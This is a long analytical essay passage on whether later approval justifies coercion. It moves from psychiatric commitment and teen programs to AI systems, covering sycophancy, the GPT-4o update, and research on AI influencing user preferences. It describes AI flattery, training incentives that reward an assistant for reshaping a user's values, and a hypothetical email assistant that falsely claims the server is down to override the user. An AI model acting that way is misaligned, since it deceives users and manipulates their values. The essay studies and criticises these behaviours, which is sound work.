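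Having authority over a child doesn't justify every use of it. Parents may insist on piano lessons without much justification, but they need far more to keep a child in a locked facility for a year.

### How often psychiatric patients approve later

The best tests of the "thank you" theory come from adult psychiatric hospitals, where researchers interviewed patients soon after they arrived and again weeks or months later.

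*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner et al., 1999) reports interviews with 433 patients at two American hospitals within two days of admission, 140 of whom were there involuntarily. The researchers interviewed 270 of the 433 again a few weeks after discharge, when no law compelled them to accept treatment. Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in a hospital, 33 (52 percent) now said they had needed it.

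This supports Stone, but less than it first appears. Nine patients changed their minds in the other direction, so the number who saw a need for treatment rose only from 198 to 222 out of 262. Some of the 64 who at first denied needing treatment had entered voluntarily. Among those who had entered involuntarily, 61 percent still denied it.

The largest study, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2010), covered 11 European countries. Involuntary patients rated their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and scores above 5 counted as approval. After one month 55 percent approved, and after three months 63 percent. The other 37 percent included 11 percent who chose the midpoint.

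In a study of 778 involuntary patients in England, 40 percent of those interviewed a year later thought their admission had been justified, according to *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*.

All three studies lost many patients to follow-up. The last column shows the lowest and highest possible approval rates if everyone in the second column had answered.

| Study | Patients | Answered later | Approved | Possible range |
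|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues, those who first denied a need | about 104 | 64 | 52% | 32–70% |
| Priebe and colleagues, after three months | 4,651 eligible | 1,497 | 63% | 20–88% |
| English hospitals, after one year | 1,570 eligible | 396 | 40% | 10–85% |

The true figures are probably not near either extreme, because in the first two studies the patients whom researchers reached again resembled those they did not on the traits measured. Even if the reported figures are accurate, a doctor who predicted that an involuntary patient would later approve would be wrong between a third and three-fifths of the time.

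Some of those who later approve never objected. In the Norwegian study that reports the English result, nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in the hospital. Their later approval doesn't reflect a change of mind, so it can't show that doctors were right to overrule a refusal.

Approval also doesn't clearly grow with time. Priebe and colleagues report 50 percent approval after three months at 20 other English hospitals, higher than the 40 percent after a year. The two samples differ, so approval may not have fallen.

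### Needing treatment and being grateful for it

Stone predicted that patients would be grateful, but most of these questions measured something weaker. A patient can agree that an admission was necessary and still resent how it happened.

Gardner and colleagues found that patients' feelings about being admitted hardly changed between the two interviews, nor did their views of how much they had been coerced and how fairly they had been treated. The researchers concluded that coerced patients did not seem grateful, even if they had come to think that they needed the hospital. Patients who had felt coerced were also less likely to change their minds about needing it (20 of 45, compared with 13 of 18 who hadn't felt coerced).

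A South African study, *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, found a similar gap at discharge. Two-thirds of the patients recognized they had needed to be in the hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased they had been admitted. In a Swedish study described in *Coercion in psychiatric care*, 51 percent of committed patients and 38 percent of voluntary patients said someone had violated them as a person during their care, which suggests the problem isn't limited to patients who are legally committed.

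*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries, found that patients whom staff had medicated by force were less likely to approve of their admission three months later (58 percent, compared with 65 percent of other patients). Staff may have used force on patients who were more opposed from the start, so the force itself may not explain the difference.

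### How far teenagers in programs resemble these patients

Other people judged the refusals of both adult hospital patients and teenagers in private programs to be unreliable, and expected both groups to agree later. But the "thank you" theory fits the hospital patients better.

Most of the European patients had schizophrenia. Stone's theory assumes that an acute illness impairs a person's judgment and that treatment restores it, often within weeks, so the same adult can then look back and judge the treatment. A teenager sent away for truancy or quarrels at home may have no such illness. Their judgment matures over years, during which many other things also change them.

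The hospital stays were also shorter, and the law restricted them more. Pennsylvania allowed emergency detention for five days and Virginia for 72 hours. Both states allowed it only for people who were mentally ill and met further conditions, such as being dangerous or unable to care for themselves. A parent can place a teenager in a private program without a hearing, often for more than a year.

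Among teenagers, affection for their parents could raise approval, while longer confinement and the lack of a hearing could lower it. In the European study, approval ranged from 46 percent at the Swedish site to 86 percent at the Italian one, and differences in the patients' diagnoses and symptoms didn't explain the gap. Priebe and colleagues noticed that Germany and Slovakia, with strong legal protections for patients, had some of the most positive views, and England, with the weakest, had some of the most negative. They called any such explanation speculative, and Sweden, which also protects patients well, doesn't fit it. Because approval varied so much between sites, it is unsafe to assume that the 63 percent average would hold for a ranch in Utah.

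### Approval that the act itself produced

If later approval were enough to justify an act, people could justify anything they did to someone by making that person approve of it afterward. Howard discusses a case from the philosopher John Rawls in which a psychiatrist considers giving a patient shock treatment that will replace one of the patient's philosophical beliefs with another. Afterward the patient will sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought this endorsement did nothing to justify the treatment.

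Chwang replies that brainwashing undermines consent given before an act as well as approval given after it. If someone brainwashes you into agreeing to an operation next week, your agreement is worthless, but that doesn't make all consent before operations worthless. Chwang holds that approval counts if the person reached it through their own reasoning, but admits to having no exact account of which causes are acceptable.

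Howard adds that every value has some cause, including the ones people learn from good parents. A woman whose parents forced her to take piano lessons may approve of the lessons only because they taught her to love music. But she can explain what is good about music, and her explanation doesn't depend on her parents having made her practice.

This is a good answer to the claim that approval never counts if the treatment caused it, but it doesn't help programs that release teenagers only once they agree that they needed treatment. Such pressure can change what people sincerely believe, though the effects in experiments so far have been small. A program that wants to rely on its graduates' approval would need to show that they formed it in some better way. It could start by letting students disagree without losing phone calls or having to stay months longer.

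### Deciding before any approval exists

When a transport team comes for a 15-year-old at night, the only opinion she has expressed is a refusal. The philosopher Donald VanDeVeer objected that if later consent could justify an act, whether the act was right would depend on luck, because the person might die before consenting, as some teenagers in the programs have.

Chwang answers that people can judge an act either by its outcome or by what the person acting could reasonably expect. A surgeon who is tricked into believing that a patient agreed to an operation has a reasonable expectation of consent, even though the patient did not consent. Parents who reasonably expect their daughter's later approval are in the same position, even if she never gives it.

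But this reply makes the testimonial much less important. If a reasonable expectation of approval justifies the act, parents need good evidence beforehand of how likely approval is, and a program's hand-picked graduates don't provide it. What their daughter says ten years later doesn't change what they knew that night. Dworkin's comparison with a wager is also a little too favorable to the parents, because the child suffers most of the harm if they lose.

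Chwang's hardest case is a man who has sex with women who refuse, correctly expecting that they will change their attitude afterward. Chwang is willing to grant that this is still rape, on the grounds that refusal typically carries extra weight where sex is concerned. That is reasonable, but refusal should plausibly also carry extra weight when someone faces months of confinement, with strangers controlling when they eat, sleep and speak to their family. A defender can answer that a small child's refusal isn't competent, but that answer is much harder to give for a 17-year-old.

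People can also change their minds more than once, as some of Straight's former counselors did. Chwang notes that people vacillate before an act too, and that their latest opinion isn't always the one to respect, since they might be drunk or frightened. Someone therefore has to decide which of a person's opinions counts, and a program that quotes graduates at 18 has chosen the opinion that favors it.

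### When complaints count as symptoms

Suppose 100 people leave an institution, and 63 thank the staff while 37 complain. If the staff treat every complaint as a sign that the person is still ill or in denial, they are left with 63 opinions they count as valid, all favorable. If only ten people had thanked them, they would have counted only those ten, and approval would still have been unanimous. Because this method gives unanimous approval in both cases, its result can't support the institution.

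Psychiatrists use the word "insight" for a patient's recognition of being ill and needing treatment. Priebe and colleagues suggest that patients with schizophrenia had more negative views of their admission partly because they more often lack insight. The South African study found that anger about being admitted was associated with poor insight. But its insight scale also measured whether patients recognized that they had needed the hospital, so a patient could score lower simply for disagreeing with the admission.

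Some patients are too ill to see that they need help. To tell them apart from patients who are right to object, researchers need evidence other than the objection, such as the severity of symptoms. Gardner and colleagues found that patients who denied needing a hospital had less severe symptoms, on average, than those who agreed they needed one. Some of the patients who denied it may have been correct, but the researchers acknowledged that they had no way to check.

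Critics of the programs make the same mistake in reverse if they attribute every grateful statement to brainwashing and accept every complaint at face value. No former participant's account could then count as evidence against their view.

### Why being glad can be a bad reason

Even approval that is sincere, well informed and free of manipulation may not show that a decision was right. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why with the example of a 14-year-old girl who is thinking about having a baby. She can predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it, so she concludes that she should conceive now.

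The girl is right that she will later be glad she had a child at 14, and her gladness will be reasonable. But she is wrong to conclude that she should have one now, because she would be much better off waiting until she is ready to be a mother. At 30 she will prefer what happened because she loves a particular child, a reason she doesn't have at 14 because that child doesn't exist yet.

The reasoning assumes that if you know you will reasonably prefer something later, and you will be in no worse position to judge it then, you should prefer it now. A similar principle may well hold for beliefs, because they aim at the truth and the truth about a given fact stays the same, but what it is reasonable to want can change because it depends partly on whom you love and who you have become.

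The girl would also be glad she had waited, because she would have a different child in her twenties and love that one. If she should do whatever she predicts she will be glad she did, then she should both conceive now and wait, which is impossible.

Harman accepts such reasoning in some cases. If you expect to be glad tomorrow that you stayed home to finish a paper instead of going to a movie, that is a good reason to stay home. You will be glad because finishing the paper is the better choice. The reasoning fails when you will be glad for another reason, such as attachment to a person or an inability to identify with who you would otherwise have been.

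Many testimonials arise this way. A woman who met her closest friends at a boarding school, or who says that it made her who she is, may reasonably not want a different past. But if her parents had kept her at home, she might have made other friends and been just as attached to the person she became. Harman similarly argues that it can be reasonable to value the lessons of a terrible experience afterward, even though it would be unreasonable to want the experience beforehand.

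*Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses about whether to have children, because they may mistake gladness that their own children exist for evidence that having children was the better choice. A graduate of a coercive youth program who sincerely recommends it to a worried family could be making the same mistake.

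### Getting used to fewer options

The social theorist Jon Elster described another way approval can mislead. An *adaptive preference* is one that a person forms, without noticing, because their options have shrunk. Elster's example is the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

Howard applies the idea to a story about an old circus clown from the Fratellini family. The clown said on French television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but he also knew that the injury would close off most other lives. He couldn't have known in advance whether his son would truly value being a clown or only make the best of it, so the son's gratitude can't justify what the father did.

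A long stay in a program also closes off some options. Someone who spent the ages of 15 to 17 in a program can't have those years at home, and may find the loss easier to live with if they decide those years would have gone badly. That doesn't show that any particular graduate reasons this way. Some teenagers leave with more options than they had, for instance because they stopped using heroin or finished high school.

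Howard disagrees with Harman about how to repair the reasoning. Howard thinks gladness that comes from who a person has become can still count, provided that parents consider every option. They should ask whether their child would reasonably be glad if they acted and whether the child would reasonably regret it if they didn't. If the child would be glad either way, the parents can't decide based on later approval and need other reasons.

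Researchers could ask adults whose parents considered a program but kept them at home whether they now wish they had been sent. If most are glad they stayed home, later approval from those who went is weak support for sending anyone. If many wish they had been sent, that would be better evidence for the programs than more testimonials.

### Emergencies

The case for later approval as a justification for coercion is most convincing in emergencies. In Mill's example, an officer may seize someone about to cross an unsafe bridge and turn them back if there is no time to warn them. Chwang thinks subsequent consent explains this well, because almost anyone would say afterward that they didn't mind.

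A simpler explanation is that the person already wanted not to fall into the river. The officer acts on that wish, and the later thanks confirm that the officer guessed it correctly. Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that the interference was justified even if the person later condemns it, as long as nobody could have known that they would object, but that any further interference is then wrong.

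Some psychiatric patients describe their treatment in a similar way. According to *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of interview studies, some patients saw coercion as the only possible solution because they couldn't recognize at the time that they needed help. One called it "my first encounter with care". Others saw their hospitalization as a violation. The favorable accounts are good evidence that a refusal made in an acute crisis doesn't always express what a person wants.

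A suicidal teenager in an emergency room is like the person on the bridge. Doctors who keep her there for a few days can reasonably expect that she will want to be alive next month, and they can ask her again once the crisis has passed. Katherine Gibbons's parents had reason to fear for her life, and that could justify holding her while the danger lasted. But she spent ten months in treatment, and for most of that time someone could have explained the options to her and asked what she wanted. Her parents would need a different argument for overruling her answer.

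## AI systems that cite a user's later endorsement

An AI system can steer a user toward one choice, withhold something the user asked for, persuade the user to change their mind, or override an instruction. If the user approves afterward, the developer can offer that approval as proof that the system was right, much as program owners cite grateful graduates. Developers can also train the next version of the system on that approval, which program owners can't do.

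### Real and hypothetical cases

Most real cases involve influence without force. Chatbots tend to agree with and flatter their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*, and users often rate them well for it. In 2025 OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of ChatGPT partly because the people who tried it liked it.

OpenAI has also overridden users' choices. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the company confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. Cases in which a system overrides a user's refusal and its developer then cites the user's thanks are still largely hypothetical. An email assistant might, for example, see a user writing a furious resignation letter at 2 a.m., falsely claim that the mail server is down, and get a grateful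 message in the morning.

The comparison with confined teenagers is loose. Most chatbot users chose the product and can close it. They usually give their approval within seconds, so a thumbs-up is more like a note written during a teenager's stay than a graduate's view ten years later. But a chatbot user may not notice any influence, while a teenager in a wilderness program knows that someone sent them there.

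### A model of changing preferences

Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which preferences can change and the AI system can help to change them. At each step, the system takes an action that can alter both the outside world and the person's *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own *reward function*, a rule for scoring actions, so the same action can score well by a person's new standards and badly by their old ones.

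Suppose a user likes to spend evenings with a few old friends. An assistant can either leave the user alone or spend a month changing the user's values so that the user would rather talk to it.

- Leaving the user alone scores 5 by the user's original values.
- Changing the user scores 2 by those original values and 9 by the new ones.

A system trained to maximize the user's final approval gets an approval score of 5 if it leaves the user's values alone and 9 if it changes them, so it changes them. The user's approval is sincere, and they might repeat it in a confidential interview years later. But the change made things worse by the standards the user held before the system interfered.

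The fact that 9 is more than 5 does not show that the user ended up better off, because the two numbers come from different standards and nothing in the model makes a point on one equal to a point on the other.

The numbers also can't establish whether the change was bad. The same numbers would fit a heavy drinker who hated the idea of giving up alcohol and was later glad to be sober. Carroll and colleagues note that their own examples can also be retold, with identical mathematics, so that the influence seems welcome. Someone has to judge which changes are legitimate, because the final score doesn't measure legitimacy.

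### Whose values should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give such a system. Three of them differ only in which cognitive state does the scoring. If θ₀ is the person's state at the start, θₜ the state at step t and θ_H the state at the end, the system maximizes one of these sums over all the steps:

- initial reward: the sum of the scores by θ₀
- real-time reward: the sum of the scores by θₜ, whatever it is at each step
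- final reward: the sum of the scores by θ_H

To apply all eight to the example, suppose each step lasts a month, the new values take effect after the first month, and the user's values would otherwise stay the same. Every later month with the assistant then scores 9 by the new values.

| Objective | Whose values do the scoring | What the assistant does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Changes the user | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
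| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Changes the user if the plan covers two months or more | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Leaves the user alone | Can lock in early values, even harmful ones |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Leaves the user alone | Gives up on helping the user's values improve |
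| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, with influence on values forbidden | Leaves the user alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic | The user's now, for the next step only | Leaves the user alone | Ignores later harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | All the sets the user could come to have, which must each rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Leaves the user alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

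Under real-time reward, the better choice depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over one month, leaving the user alone scores 5 and changing the user scores 2. Over two months, changing the user scores 2 + 9 = 11 and leaving them alone scores 5 + 5 = 10, and the lead grows every month after that. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that if a permanent change raises the average score at all, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to make it.

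A short planning period isn't a reliable solution, because a system that plans only for the next click is rewarded for showing clickbait, which people click on now and resent later.

Scoring by the original values can also go wrong, even though it looks safest. If a therapy chatbot learns a man's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, it may keep encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Serving the original values can even mean changing a person in a way he will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that serves his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

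In the invented example, an AI following five of the eight objectives would not try to change the user. It would also do nothing to stop the drinker from drinking. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they examined either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical in many settings.

The paper also argues that common training methods resemble the riskier objectives. Training recommender systems on clicks approximates real-time reward. The standard way of training chatbots approximates final reward, because people compare responses after reading them, when a response may already have flattered or misled them. The paper's formal model assumes that the developer knows exactly how people's preferences work. It shows that an incentive to influence users can arise without anyone intending it, but not how often real systems act on that incentive.

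### What Anthropic found in real conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for harmful influence in real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- *Reality distortion:* the AI could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is stalking them.
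- *Value judgment distortion:* the user leaves moral judgments to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion:* the user leaves personal decisions to the AI, for instance by sending a breakup message that it wrote.

AI models read the conversations to protect privacy. One filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

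Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

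These ratings measure what a conversation could do to a user, because a transcript seldom shows what happened next. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me", but most people who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret.

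To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average.

Approval was well below average, however, where there were signs that a user had actually acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs. It was above average where a user had actually adopted false beliefs. The researchers relied partly on expressions of regret to identify the first two groups, which explains part of the contrast. But it also makes sense that people give lower ratings when they have noticed a harm, and a person who believes a false story has not noticed one.

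The ratings don't show that users want to be misled, because people chose whether to rate a conversation and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Training on human preferences also may not pass on the whole bias. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't much change how common such answers were.

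### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly because users had approved of it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

User approval influenced both the update's training and the decision to launch it. OpenAI trained the model with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It finished releasing the update on April 25, began withdrawing it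 three days later, and admitted that launching it had been "the wrong call".

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, just as a longer planning period helps with clickbait, but it would not help with influence that lasts. In the invented example, the changed user has a satisfaction score of 9 every month, so a developer who measures satisfaction over a year has even more reason to make the change. OpenAI later made a better promise, to block a launch over problems such as sycophancy even when tests with users look good.

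### Testimonials for a withdrawn model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. One user called the model "my safe haven". About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks.

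These testimonials have the same selection bias as those in program brochures. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. The hashtag is a demand to keep the model, so people who were glad to see it go had little reason to use it. Wu's collection of 61,846 posts comes from the same hashtag.

OpenAI restored the model within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had wanted more time to adapt and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day when the company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. That figure isn't a fair measure of support either, because it may include users on free accounts, and OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers.

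By then OpenAI also faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026).

Some observers see the protest as a warning sign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's concern that a model designed for emotional closeness can lead its users to fight its removal. That may be true of some users, but some objections were practical. One user had built a creative business around the model and lost it without notice.

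Many users also saw OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o as paternalism, and one compared the company to "a tyrant parent". OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. Even if the same users are glad in two years that GPT-4o is gone, their approval won't settle whether OpenAI was right to remove it.

### Controlled studies of sycophancy

Experiments can measure people's opinions of an AI system separately from its effects on them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.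 They also rated the answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

One chatbot endorsed what the person had done and the other disapproved. There was no neutral version, so part of the difference could come from criticism rather than flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or no chatbot. People who used the sycophantic one found the conversations more helpful and felt better understood than people who used the neutral one. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

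That is a small effect (0.20 standard deviations), and the people affected didn't spend less time with others. As in the Cambridge-Somerville study, researchers could detect it only by comparing groups. In a separate test, 500 people talked to all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they most wanted to continue with.

Neither study could check whether the advice was correct, since conflicts between people rarely have a right answer. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied debugging, which does have right answers. Beginners tried to fix machine learning programs with a chatbot's help. A highly sycophantic version reinforced their mistakes and led them to rely on it too much, so they did poorly. Most of them didn't notice the sycophancy.

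In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one AI model different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first ended with 81.9 percent of its answers correct, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version and 8.7 percent for the most sycophantic one. In separate tests with about 400 people, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, but when they used the chatbots to improve an email, the results were equally good whichever version had helped. The lower ratings may reflect a colder tone, because the instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to disagree.

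More flattery doesn't always improve people's opinions of an AI. In Naveed and Fain's study, the versions told to be sycophantic got no better ratings than the ordinary one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. People thought better of the AI when its replies were neutral or mildly affirming than when they were critical, but their opinions fell as the replies became more flattering, because the AI seemed biased and too eager to please. Approval is probably most misleading when the flattery is mild enough to be mistaken for good judgment.

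### What would make endorsement informative

Suppose the company behind the 2 a.m. email assistant wants to know whether holding back angry messages is good for people. So far it knows that 90 percent of the users who rated the feature liked it. With some effort, it could collect much better evidence.

The most valuable step is for the company to ask users on a calm afternoon, before the assistant holds any messages, whether they want late-night messages held, which ones and for how long. The company stores the answers. When a user is grateful the next morning, it can compare that gratitude with answers the assistant had no chance to influence. Prior agreement also gives permission in advance, so the company doesn't have to rely on consent given afterward. The agreement should expire after a while and be easy to change, because old instructions can bind people to choices they no longer want.

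The company then needs a comparison group, which is far easier to arrange for software than for a wilderness program. It could take 2,000 people who have agreed to the feature and randomly choose 1,000 to get it now, while the other 1,000 wait three months. Suppose that after three months, 800 of the first group say they are glad to have had it. In that same group of 1,000, 120 people sent a message they later had to apologize for, compared with 180 in the group still waiting. The feature works, but it spared only about 6 people in 100 an apology, and most of the 800 who were glad to have it would not have had to apologize without it.

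Apologies are a useful measure because they don't depend on what the user thinks of the assistant. A similar measure for a coding assistant could be whether the program runs, and for a tutor, an exam that someone else grades. But counting apologies means reading people's mail, which needs separate permission, and some questions, such as whether an evening was well spent, have no answer independent of the user's opinion.

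The company should also survey everyone who was in the trial, including those who turned the feature off or closed their accounts and so won't see a pop-up in the app.

The company should also ask the user some months later. Sharma and colleagues point out that a user who regrets following an AI's advice may never return to say so. A delay allows time for the consequences to appear and for the initial relief to fade. It doesn't correct for a lasting change in the user's values, so the company also needs the record from the calm afternoon.

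Users have to be free to refuse the assistant's intervention. When an assistant delays a message but shows a "send now" button, the company can count how often users press it and check whether they later regret it. If the assistant pretends that the server is down instead, users can't refuse the delay, so the company has no refusals to count. Users must also be able to complain without losing anything, and someone other than the assistant should ask their opinion.

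Even this trial would not show how people fare when an assistant overrides them without asking, because everyone in it had agreed to the feature.

### Meta-preferences, hindsight and reflection

Some proposals are meant to improve the endorsement itself, for instance by using *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish they didn't. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent such wishes, so they suggest extending it to let people score both a change in their values and the results of that change.

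Suppose the user in the invented example objects to being changed without being asked, and this subtracts 6 points. The changed user's score falls from 9 to 3, below 5, so the assistant leaves the user alone. A drinker's request for help losing the taste for alcohol could instead add points, allowing help that most objectives in the table would rule out.

This works only if the developer records the meta-preference beforehand, because an assistant that can change what a user values can also change whether they mind being changed, which returns the score to 9. Even an early meta-preference may not be decisive. For example, someone who grew up in a closed religious group may sincerely want never to doubt its teachings.

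Another proposal is *hindsight feedback*, in which people judge advice only after they have seen how it turned out. This deals well with missing information. For example, a beginner may praise a chatbot's fix for a program, then change their mind when the program crashes. In Anthropic's ratings, users gave low marks where they had acted on the AI's words and regretted it, but users who had adopted false beliefs gave high marks. Hindsight doesn't correct errors in the beliefs or values a person uses to look back, so the hindsight rating in the invented example is a 9.

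A more demanding standard is what a person would endorse *on reflection*, with full information and time to think. Some developers' published guidelines for their models appeal to this idea. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, it resembles the privileged objective, with an idealized version of the user doing the scoring. Its great advantage is that the 9 doesn't settle the question, because the changed user might take a different view after learning how the assistant had steered them, or after a long talk with one of the old friends.

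Nobody can interview the idealized user, so the developer has to predict whether that user would approve, and it has a financial interest in predicting approval. Carroll and colleagues also note that people may never reach the state of mind they aspire to.

A developer could test part of the claim by picking users at random, telling them exactly how the system had influenced them and what it would otherwise have done, and having an independent interviewer ask a week later whether they approve. If approval fell from 90 percent to 40 percent, the original figure would be weak evidence. If approval stayed high, the developer would have better evidence, but it would still come from people the system had changed.

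The most cautious rule is that a change in a user must meet standards the user recorded beforehand and have the user's approval once its consequences are clear. This would block an assistant from replacing a user's friends. It would also block some changes that people would rightly welcome, such as the recovery of a drinker who did not want to quit. That loss is usually acceptable for a commercial product used by millions of people, because those who want to change can say so in advance.

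### Acting first in a crisis

In an emergency there may be no recorded wishes and no time to ask for any. Sharma and colleagues, whose study is otherwise about protecting users' autonomy, argue that immediate safety should come before empowerment for people in acute crisis, because respecting their independence could delay the help they need.

When a user says they are about to kill themselves, a chatbot can refuse to describe methods, urge the person to call a crisis line and stay on the subject, even if the person has told it to drop the matter. The danger known at that moment justifies this whether or not the person later approves, as it does for a suicidal teenager in an emergency room.

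The argument applies to fewer cases when the system is unsure who is in danger. In Anthropic's data, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, a broader category than immediate danger. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of these conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Among 30,000 conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 severe cases and 299 of the rest, so more than three-quarters of the people it flagged would not be severely vulnerable.

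Showing all 389 people a helpline number does little harm to those who don't need it, but locking their accounts or calling the police would do much more. Actions that take more away from the user should require stronger evidence of danger and end sooner. Once the danger has passed, the system should tell the user what it did and ask them to decide in advance what it should do next time.

OpenAI's switching between models falls somewhere in the middle. Sending a suicidal user to a more careful model is easy to defend. But the company described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", and most people who talk to a chatbot about a divorce or a dead parent are not in an emergency.
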